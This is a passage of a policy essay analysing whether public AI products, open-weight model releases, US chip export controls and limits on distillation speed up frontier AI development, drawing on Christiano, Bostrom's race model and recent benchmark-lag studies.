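GATE has no companies or customers. A single planner makes every investment decision to maximize the present value of people's consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance what a given amount of compute will automate, and can invest before any product has sold. ChatGPT would have made no difference to this planner because it would have revealed nothing new. An optional version removes this foresight. Investors start with beliefs about how much compute automation requires and revise them as they see results,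 and their uncertainty tends to reduce investment. This better describes 2022, when the technology existed but few investors believed in the market for it. GATE can't measure the effect of one product launch, but it suggests that use can matter both by producing the output that pays for the next round of investment and by giving people evidence for deciding whether to invest.

### How much slower without public products?

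A simple illustration shows how much could depend on this loop. Suppose that the compute behind the leading models grows 4.5-fold a year when companies can sell to the public, and 2.5-fold a year when they cannot. The first rate is the middle of the four- to fivefold trend that Epoch AI reports for frontier training runs, with little data after early 2025. The second is an assumption. If compute grows *g*-fold a year, the time it takes to grow a hundredfold is

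*t* = ln 100 / ln *g*

This gives 3.1 years with public products and 5.0 years without them, a delay of about two years.

The result is very sensitive to both rates. The latest measured figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from November 2026, is a 2.6-fold rise in compute capacity over a year. Compute capacity is different from the size of training runs, but the figure shows what happens if the faster growth does not last.

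| Assumed growth per year without public products | Years to a hundredfold increase | Delay if growth with products is 4.5-fold | Delay if growth with products is 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3 | 0.3 years | – |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.1 years | – |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 2.0 years | 0.2 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 8.3 years | 6.5 years |

The delay almost disappears with the measured growth rate of 2.6 and the original 2.5 for a world without products. That 2.5 is probably too high. If compute grows only 2.6-fold a year with more than $100 billion in annual revenue, it would surely grow more slowly without any revenue.

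One way to choose the second rate, for a world without public products, is to ask who would pay for the growth. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if developers kept their spending flat, compute would grow about 1.3-fold a year. For 2.5-fold growth a year, they would have to nearly double their spending annually. A developer that started at $1 billion a year would be spending about $26 billion a year after five years. Alphabet could fund that from advertising without selling any AI, but its shareholders would want a reason for the spending. The second rate therefore depends more on whether developers would have a reason to spend than on whether they could find the money, and I know of no evidence that would determine it.

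Progress also depends on better algorithms. If they tripled the value of each calculation every year in both scenarios, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year with public products and 7.5-fold without them. A hundredfold increase would then take 1.8 years with public products and 2.3 years without, so the delay would shrink to about six months. The delay would be longer if finding those algorithms also took compute that only customers' money could buy.

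### Does lost time come back?

The illustration assumes that slower growth would stay slow. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team until 2021 and helped develop training from human feedback, gave reasons in 2023 to doubt that.

Early that year, Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. A critic had suggested that the launch brought in about $10 billion of extra AI investment, or 2 to 5% of the critic's broad estimate of the total. Christiano thought an increase of that size would bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. The critic put the whole effect at 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly into general-purpose AI and because a race between Google and Microsoft could have large effects. Christiano's main objection was that people credit too many events with decisive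 influence. GPT-3, Google's choices, better chips and the existence of OpenAI also affected investment, and the effects people claim for each can't add up to more than the total variation.

In July 2023 Christiano made a more general argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. The essay is mainly about language model agents, programs that have a model work through a task in steps. If few people invest in making such agents work, easy improvements pile up. Once the value of agents becomes obvious, investment rises sharply and developers make all those improvements in a short time. Making some of them earlier leaves fewer to make in that later burst. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.9 days.

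Christiano thought a day with very powerful systems available was worth about two days in 2023, because researchers would have more realistic failures to study and governments would be more attentive. By that estimate, losing one day early and regaining half a day later breaks even. If late days are worth more than twice as much, as Christiano believed they were for policy, the acceleration does some good.

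The same reasoning changes the illustration. Suppose compute grows 2.5-fold a year for two years because nobody is allowed to sell to the public, and then a launch sets off sevenfold annual growth as companies catch up. The hundredfold increase takes 3.4 years, so the delay is about four months instead of two years. The final sixteenfold increase takes 1.4 years, compared with 1.8 at the steady 4.5-fold rate. Society would get slightly more time overall but less of it near the end, when it may matter most.

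ChatGPT released unused potential. OpenAI had already offered models of this family for more than two years, but most of the public had no idea how good they had become. People found out within weeks once they could use one in a free chat window. This supports Christiano's view that delay can end in a jump.

But the argument is much weaker for chips. Companies can quickly improve a program that runs on an existing model, and they can buy chips that other customers would have used, but once chip factories reach capacity, making more chips requires new factories. Christiano recognized this, and expected more and better compute to speed up later progress too, so that none of the lost time would be recovered and more would be lost. ChatGPT's largest lasting effect was probably on data center construction and chip production, so less of the time lost to it is likely to be recovered than the half-day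 figure suggests.

Christiano also thought that better public understanding of what AI can do makes developers more careful and governments more likely to act, and made a "wild guess" that these benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration. That estimate concerned published information about capabilities, such as test results. A mass product informs far more people but also brings in far more money, so the ratio does not apply to ChatGPT.

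### Would the boom have come anyway?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, so money from ChatGPT did not pay for the next big advance. Google had conversational models of its own by then, and Anthropic was training an assistant with human feedback. Christiano expected the public to discover what language models could do no later than GPT-4's release, less than four months after ChatGPT's. On this view, ChatGPT's launch brought the boom forward by a few months at most.

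Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That growth did not visibly speed up after ChatGPT's release. However, each further increase costs more than the last. A company can spend 4.5 times as much on a $1 million training run without needing anyone's approval, but it can't keep multiplying its spending like that for long once runs cost $100 million. Revenue may therefore have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed.

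Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the effect of launching ChatGPT from the effect of public access in general. If OpenAI had held back, another company would probably have released something similar before long, so Christiano's estimate of a few weeks' delay could be about right for that one decision. But we can infer little from it about a world in which no company could sell such a product. Developers would then have had to raise tens of billions of dollars a year from people who had never seen a customer pay, and the delay could plausibly have been a year or more. This second comparison is the relevant one for Cottier's claim, which is about the general effect of spreading use.

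The ChatGPT case counts against the progress claim. Hosted use spread to a billion people while the means of building frontier models stayed with a handful of companies, and revenue from that use helped those companies advance faster. Cottier could answer that revenue matters only because it buys chips and talent, which are inputs to development. That is true, but those inputs went to companies that already had the most of them, so the acceleration did not require new developers to gain the ability to build.

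If sales to the public pay for frontier development, a broad limit on those sales would also delay dangerous misaligned systems, and so would do more against misalignment than Cottier expected. Most limits that governments might consider are much narrower. Closing criminals' accounts or refusing questions about weapons costs a developer almost no revenue, so it would hardly slow development. Even a broad limit would slow development less if investors were willing to fund models that a company used only internally, for example to do AI research.

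## Downloadable models from Llama to DeepSeek and Kimi

OpenAI could use ChatGPT's popularity to fund development because it kept the model's weights private. Meta and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, let other people download theirs, so anyone with enough hardware could run the models without paying the developer. The releases differed in how much outsiders could learn from them about building a model, which makes it possible to separate the effect of releasing weights on the pace of AI from the effect of publishing methods.

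### What each release disclosed

| Release | Parameters | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, February 2023 | Up to 65 billion | Weights, and a paper that mostly combined known methods |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | Weights, and a detailed report on design and training |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 671 billion | Weights, and a recipe for training a model to reason |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Weights at very large scale |

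Meta offered Llama to approved researchers, but someone leaked it publicly within about a week. The one useful lesson for other developers in the Llama paper was that a small model gets surprisingly good if it trains on far more text than the scaling laws of the time recommended. OpenAI and Google already had better models, so they gained much less from Llama than groups that could not afford pre-training. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 turning the smallest Llama into Alpaca, a passable imitation of OpenAI's assistants.

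DeepSeek gave away more, including an explanation in its V3 report of how it kept the cost of the final training run to about $5.6 million, not counting experiments or salaries. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, cost another $294,000. Someone who downloads V3 can attempt that second stage without paying for the first.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights on July 27. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces what a website's visitors see. Few people can run K3 at home because even at four bits per weight, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 data-center chips.

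None of these developers released everything needed to repeat the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with its data recipe. Data is one of Cottier's four inputs to development.

### Two DeepSeek methods

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek first published in May 2024, makes a model cheaper to run. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it consults stored records of all the earlier ones. In a standard design with V3's dimensions, each layer of the network has 128 "heads" that track different relationships in the text, and each head keeps two lists of 128 numbers for every token. That comes to 32,768 numbers per token per layer, and a long conversation soon fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method shrinks the records:

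1. The model compresses its internal representation of a token into a list of 512 numbers.
2. It stores that list, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position.
3. When a later token needs the full records, the model derives them from the compressed list with matrices it learned in training.

V3 therefore stores 576 numbers per token per layer instead of 32,768, a 57-fold reduction. The reduction is much smaller relative to DeepSeek's competitors, because most of them already let groups of heads share records. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model stores 2,048 numbers, 3.6 times as many as V3.

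Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in February 2024 and later used for R1, is a way to train reasoning:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, showing its working.
2. A program grades them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code.
3. The training algorithm gives each answer an advantage: (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
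4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far the model may move at once.

Suppose the model writes four answers and gets one right, which earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With two right answers out of four, the advantages are only +1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, and the model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves. Older methods usually trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the computation needed for that network. When DeepSeek applied it to the V3 base model, accuracy on a difficult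 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Other developers of open models quickly adopted both methods. Moonshot built Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, on an architecture very close to V3's, including latent attention. Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen3 models, and the French company Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model. In 2025, Nvidia took Meta's Llama 3.1 weights, trained them on R1's outputs, and then applied GRPO.

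### Did the leading American laboratories adopt them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not describe their flagship models in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they used DeepSeek's methods. The available evidence points mostly to independent discovery. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1-preview, four months before R1, and Google had released one in December 2024. Anthropic released its first five weeks after R1, which left very little time to adopt R1's methods, although DeepSeek's GRPO training algorithm had been public for a year. Statements from leaders at two of the companies also support this view, though both men had a commercial interest in making them. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that V3 contained real engineering advances, but that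 they fit a trend of falling costs that American companies were already following. He expected those companies to match the advances without copying.

OpenAI rarely reveals how its models are designed, but it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In gpt-oss, groups of attention heads share records, and the model does not use latent attention. OpenAI may have chosen differently for its private models, but seven months after DeepSeek-V3 it evidently did not consider latent attention indispensable.

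Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which ideas mostly travel from closed laboratories to other developers. A closed laboratory finds something new, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead, and other developers then work out how it was done. On this account, DeepSeek's main contribution was to document an advance that the leader had kept private and make it cheaper. This helps followers a great deal but gives the leader some added efficiency at most.

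This matters for the progress claim because publishing methods is the purest form of spreading the means to build AI. The spread of GPT-3 probably moved the frontier forward, by six months on Cottier's uncertain estimate, because it led organizations with idle capacity to try an approach they had neglected. By 2025 those organizations were all pursuing it already, so a method published by a follower had less room to advance the frontier.

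### What outsiders built on Stable Diffusion

Image generation provides the best evidence that a community can advance a technology once it has the weights. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator small enough to run on a home gaming computer. It was never the best available, but users and academics added new abilities to it very quickly.

ControlNet, which three Stanford researchers published in February 2023, lets a user set the composition of a picture by supplying a sketch or a human pose. The researchers froze the original network, made a trainable copy of part of it, and joined the two through connections that started at zero, so training began from the original network's behavior and could not immediately damage that behavior. Nobody could have done this through an API, because it required changing the model's internal structure.

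People often add LoRA to the list, and they are wrong about where it came from. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to retrain a model. It leaves a large matrix of weights *W* alone and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, ordinary retraining adjusts 100 million numbers. LoRA, using two thin matrices of width 8, adjusts 160,000. Researchers at Microsoft published LoRA in June 2021, fourteen months before Stable Diffusion was released, and tested it on GPT-3, whose weights were never public. Stable Diffusion users adapted it in late 2022, and it became a popular way to share artistic styles. So researchers with access to a closed model invented the method, and the open release of Stable Diffusion let many more people find uses for it.

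It is harder to say whether any of this advanced the best image generators. The image model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 has a different design from Stable Diffusion. It builds pictures piece by piece inside a language model, and it can follow plain-language instructions for tasks that previously required special tools. The analogy with language models also weakens as those models grow, because thousands of hobbyists could retrain Stable Diffusion on one graphics card, but almost none of them can retrain Kimi K3 that way.

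### Use without improvement?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether releasing weights brings it closer. Those who doubt it point out that Meta revealed no important architecture or training secrets with Llama. They add that public weights may even help safety research more than capabilities research, because safety researchers want to examine a finished model, which a download lets them do, while capabilities researchers want to know how to train a better one. They also argue that software for running models as agents would have appeared anyway, since developers can build it using only an API.

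On the other hand, downloadable models can speed up AI progress by giving many people a shared, stable base for experiments. The products they build attract money, some of which goes back into development. This argument is much stronger if today's models are already close to advanced AI and lack only the right software around them. In that case, giving thousands of people the weights could considerably shorten the search for that software.

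Scott Alexander sided with the doubters on direct effects in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. Alexander had been among the critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open, because it then seemed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier laboratory. Models turned out to depend on enormous training runs, so someone who receives a model, Alexander wrote, can use it "but not improve upon it."

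Taken literally, that claim is too strong. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counted more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. Most are presumably trivial, but some are not. A commenter on a 2025 forum essay that criticized forecasters for leaving open models out of their scenarios cited DeepScaleR, a tiny model that was hopeless at nearly everything until $4,500 of retraining made it competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics. The commenter concluded that if the next important ability is as cheap to add as reasoning was, limits on large training runs will not contain it.

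DeepScaleR's history also supports Alexander. Its makers started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, so much of its reasoning ability came with the download. They made it better at one subject, but it did not come near the frontier in general. A fair version of Alexander's point is that people without large computing budgets can improve a downloaded model for particular purposes, but have not yet used one to overtake the leaders. Companies with such budgets are in a different position, as Nvidia's model shows.

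### How far behind

By the latest measurement, the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

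Other evaluators find longer lags. Epoch AI uses an index that merges many benchmarks. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 benchmarks by measuring the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and estimated both from which tasks each model solved.

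| Evaluator | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model overall, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Ihle and colleagues | Benchmarks with public questions, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Ihle and colleagues | Benchmarks with private questions, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

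Estimates of the lag differ partly because they are taken at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and it has fallen one day further behind every day since. The lag grows until a better open model appears, then drops. If a model starts out 64 days behind and holds the open lead for 100 days, its average lag is 114 days, close to Epoch AI's figure of four months. Quoting only the lag at release makes open models look closer than they usually are.

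The choice of test matters more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some whose questions are not public. Developers of open models probably train toward well-known tests or fail to filter the questions out of their data. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the true gap on everyday work is larger than any benchmark shows. Tests can also overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

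Abilities also spread unevenly. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. That same week, K3 was outperforming those American companies' products at web design.

These methods all date closed models from their public release. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it, so closed models' lead over downloadable ones can be much longer when unreleased models are counted.

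It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have taken about half as long in each new era to match the closed model that began it, with the time falling from 8.5 months for reasoning to 4.8 months for agents. But the best closed models may have improved greatly by the time open models match the first one. Ihle and colleagues find that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has widened since. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended one index's trend line to project that the lag would reach zero around December 3, but warned that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on December 3.

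In at least one partial exception, Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own agent tasks, though they still preferred Fable for their daily work. If open models regularly led, it would no longer make sense to treat them as followers.

### Compute or secrets

How much a release can do for the frontier depends on what keeps the leaders ahead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the causes with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

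log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term captures what one company does consistently better than others. The remainder is specific to each model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. An effect of size *d* is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*d*/0.79). The period effect between the first and last parts of the data is 0.69, so shared methods had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

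The compute behind the top models grew roughly 5,000-fold. Between Llama 2 in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, the best score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and company-specific advantages 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

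Methods matter far more at lower capability levels. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. Epoch AI's data show the same pattern for more recent models. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5 came out, with an estimated eleventh of the training compute. Some of that reduction in compute may come from training on the outputs of stronger models, but the estimates cannot isolate this effect.

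The figure for the frontier is somewhat doubtful. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outsider's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. That is eight times what Epoch AI tentatively estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which came out later. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute they assumed, and the other estimates stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9 and still be the largest factor by a wide margin.

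A bigger limitation is that the study excludes reasoning models, the advance that DeepSeek did most to spread. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them as a check, compute mattered less at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Applying the 80 to 90% figure to 2026 would require new data.

Even so, the result fits what happened after each release. Downloading a model doesn't give a company chips, so a company that lacks them can catch up with the previous generation of models much more easily than it can build the next. Within Cottier's category of development, it seems that spreading chips would advance the frontier more than spreading methods, and spreading weights would advance it least.

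### Openness and the race

Theoretical work on openness in AI predates Llama. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the effects of developers promptly publishing their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He was writing about openness of methods, at a time when no large language model had weights worth releasing.

Bostrom argued that openness spreads existing techniques to more users in the short run. Its longer-term effect on the speed of AI progress is uncertain. Researchers duplicate less work when they share ideas, but a company that cannot profit from an idea has less reason to pay for finding it. Bostrom thought that a single developer who chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, at least in basic research, whereas a rule forcing everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down. Even voluntary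 sharing might slow progress. In an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul, free inventions crowd out so much commercial research that growth slows.

If customers switch to cheap downloadable models, the companies at the frontier could lose some of the revenue that pays for their chips. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March. So far the leaders have kept growing, with Anthropic adding more than $65 billion in annualized revenue after May 2025. Fear of open competitors may also have made them work faster. Nobody has estimated how much lost revenue slows the leaders down or how much competition speeds them up.

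Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress, and worried more about how close the race would be. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front at the critical stage. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose its lead by waiting. With enough competitors, one of them will probably go ahead without the safety work.

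Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had modelled this worry as a game in a 2016 paper. Each team has a level of ability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures how much it hates to lose.

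Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The follower can win by choosing a precaution level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is unattractive as long as *e* × *s* is no larger than Δ, so the most caution the leader can afford is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

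Suppose dropping every precaution would save six months, and losing to a safe rival is half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5). A leader who is three months ahead has Δ = 0.5 and can take full precautions. If publication cuts the lead to one month, Δ falls to 1/6, the leader can take only a third of full precautions, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to two in three.

The model simplifies by assuming that only one AI matters, nobody can make an agreement, and skimping on safety always increases speed. Its results also depend on who the follower is. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, so the leader's closest rival is usually another company with closed models. An open model three months behind does not determine Δ between them, and withholding its weights would not reduce the pressure on the leaders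 to hurry.

Open followers do matter in a joint pause. If the closed companies agreed to stop for six months to work on safety, a developer three months behind could catch up halfway through and then carry on, unless it joined the agreement or depended on the leaders for new ideas. Alexander counts on a lead of about six months, during which well-controlled closed systems could help people prepare for dangerous open ones. On broad benchmarks, the lead is now shorter than that. Every method a follower publishes also helps others reach the same position, which can raise misalignment risk even if the frontier moves no faster.

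## Limits on chips and on copying rivals' outputs

American measures against Chinese AI laboratories are the closest thing so far to a test of limiting the spread of AI development. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies, and Cottier thought compute was the input most worth limiting. In 2026 American developers also began a serious effort to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both efforts as attacks on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

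The measures target followers by nationality and leave the leading developers alone. Their effects can therefore show what happens to a company a few months behind the frontier when it loses some of its inputs, but not how much AI as a whole would slow down if every developer lost them.

### Why training takes so many chips

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the training would take one chip about 40,000 years, and finishing in 100 days would require about 145,000 chips.

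The chips also have to work together. Each one processes a share of the training text, and after every step they exchange corrections so that they all continue from the same weights. A slow connection slows the whole cluster, so a developer needs its chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast links.

Memory also sets a minimum number of chips. Ten H200s have enough memory to run Kimi K3, but training it takes far more. A standard training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, which hold its current value, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that comes to 45 terabytes, which would take more than 300 H200s just to store.

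Older chips can do the same work, but if each is a third as fast, a developer needs three times as many, along with more power and more connections between them. Chip controls therefore make training slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

### Renting and smuggling

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed the controls for chips that cross a border. It had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Data centers could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where the chips could not be sent without a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could lease thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia, send its code and data over the network, and download the trained model's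 weights.

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Renting was getting harder before the government acted. In early November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had set its overseas partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

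The black market seems to be large. In *No Red Flags*, the chip-industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. For comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center power at the end of 2025. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Some of that gap arises because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a server sent through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that took the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. However, trade statistics can't show who uses the chips or whether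 a frontier developer has obtained any.

Because of legal renting and smuggling on this scale, Chinese developers never had to do without American chips in the years before November 2026. The short lag of Chinese models in those years is therefore weak evidence of what a tight restriction would do, though people sometimes take it as proof that chip controls do not work.

### What the November rule covers

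BIS closed much of the rental route on November 19, 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) gave the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main terms:

- A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is.
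- "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, at one data center or across several that share work through a network.
- The requirement also applies when a data center that bought its chips for other customers later switches to Chinese ones.
- Data centers that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.
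- Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a license too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100, that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. Running for 100 days at 40% of top speed, 760 H100s would perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations. That is eight times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and about half a percent of the estimate for Grok 4.

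Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power to train small models without the data center needing a license. They could also rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites. That would be nearly useless for one big training run, but good enough for separate experiments or running a finished model. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may also legally build a data center inside the United States and use it from abroad.

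The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had stopped enforcing that May. The older rule would have put export controls on some model weights as well as chips.

### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Faisal adds that Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027. That would be about a year after Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026.

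Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources said that the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a third estimate, that Chinese models may fall behind their competitors by up to nine months.

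These are all forecasts. By December 5 the rule had been in force for 16 days, and existing customers were still inside the 90-day window. Moonshot's figure is also based on a complete cutoff, but BIS can grant licenses. A company in Moonshot's position also has reasons to exaggerate the damage, for example to win help from its government or to excuse a late product.

Even if the figure is exactly right, how far Moonshot falls behind depends on how much each release improves. Assuming the frontier advances steadily, if each release is twice as big a step as before, Moonshot would replace its best model every twelve months instead of every six, and that model would be on average about three months further behind the frontier. If each release is the same size of step as before but takes twice as long, Moonshot would fall another six months behind with every release. Smaller updates such as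 Kimi K3.1 would reduce the lag in either case. Z.AI has already partly worked around its own delay. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design made it as good as models three or four times the size.

None of this directly slows progress at the frontier, because Moonshot and Z.AI are behind it. The rule might even speed that progress up a little. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of a B300 fell by 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. If leading American developers rent those chips, the restriction will have moved compute from followers to leaders. Cottier was concerned with when transformative AI arrives, and taking chips from one group of developers does little to change that timing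 if another group can use them.

### How distillation works

A company that is short of chips can save on them by copying. In the simplest kind of distillation:

1. The developer prepares a large number of prompts about a skill it wants its model to have, such as finding errors in programs.
2. It sends them to a stronger hosted model, usually through many accounts, and stores the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
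3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

In the last step the training algorithm minimizes

loss = −Σ log *p*(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability that the developer's own model gives to the token the stronger model actually wrote. The loss falls as the student model becomes more likely to write what its teacher wrote.

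Distillation can also be used for reinforcement learning, where a model practices on problems and a grader rewards good attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Other labs use a hosted model to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

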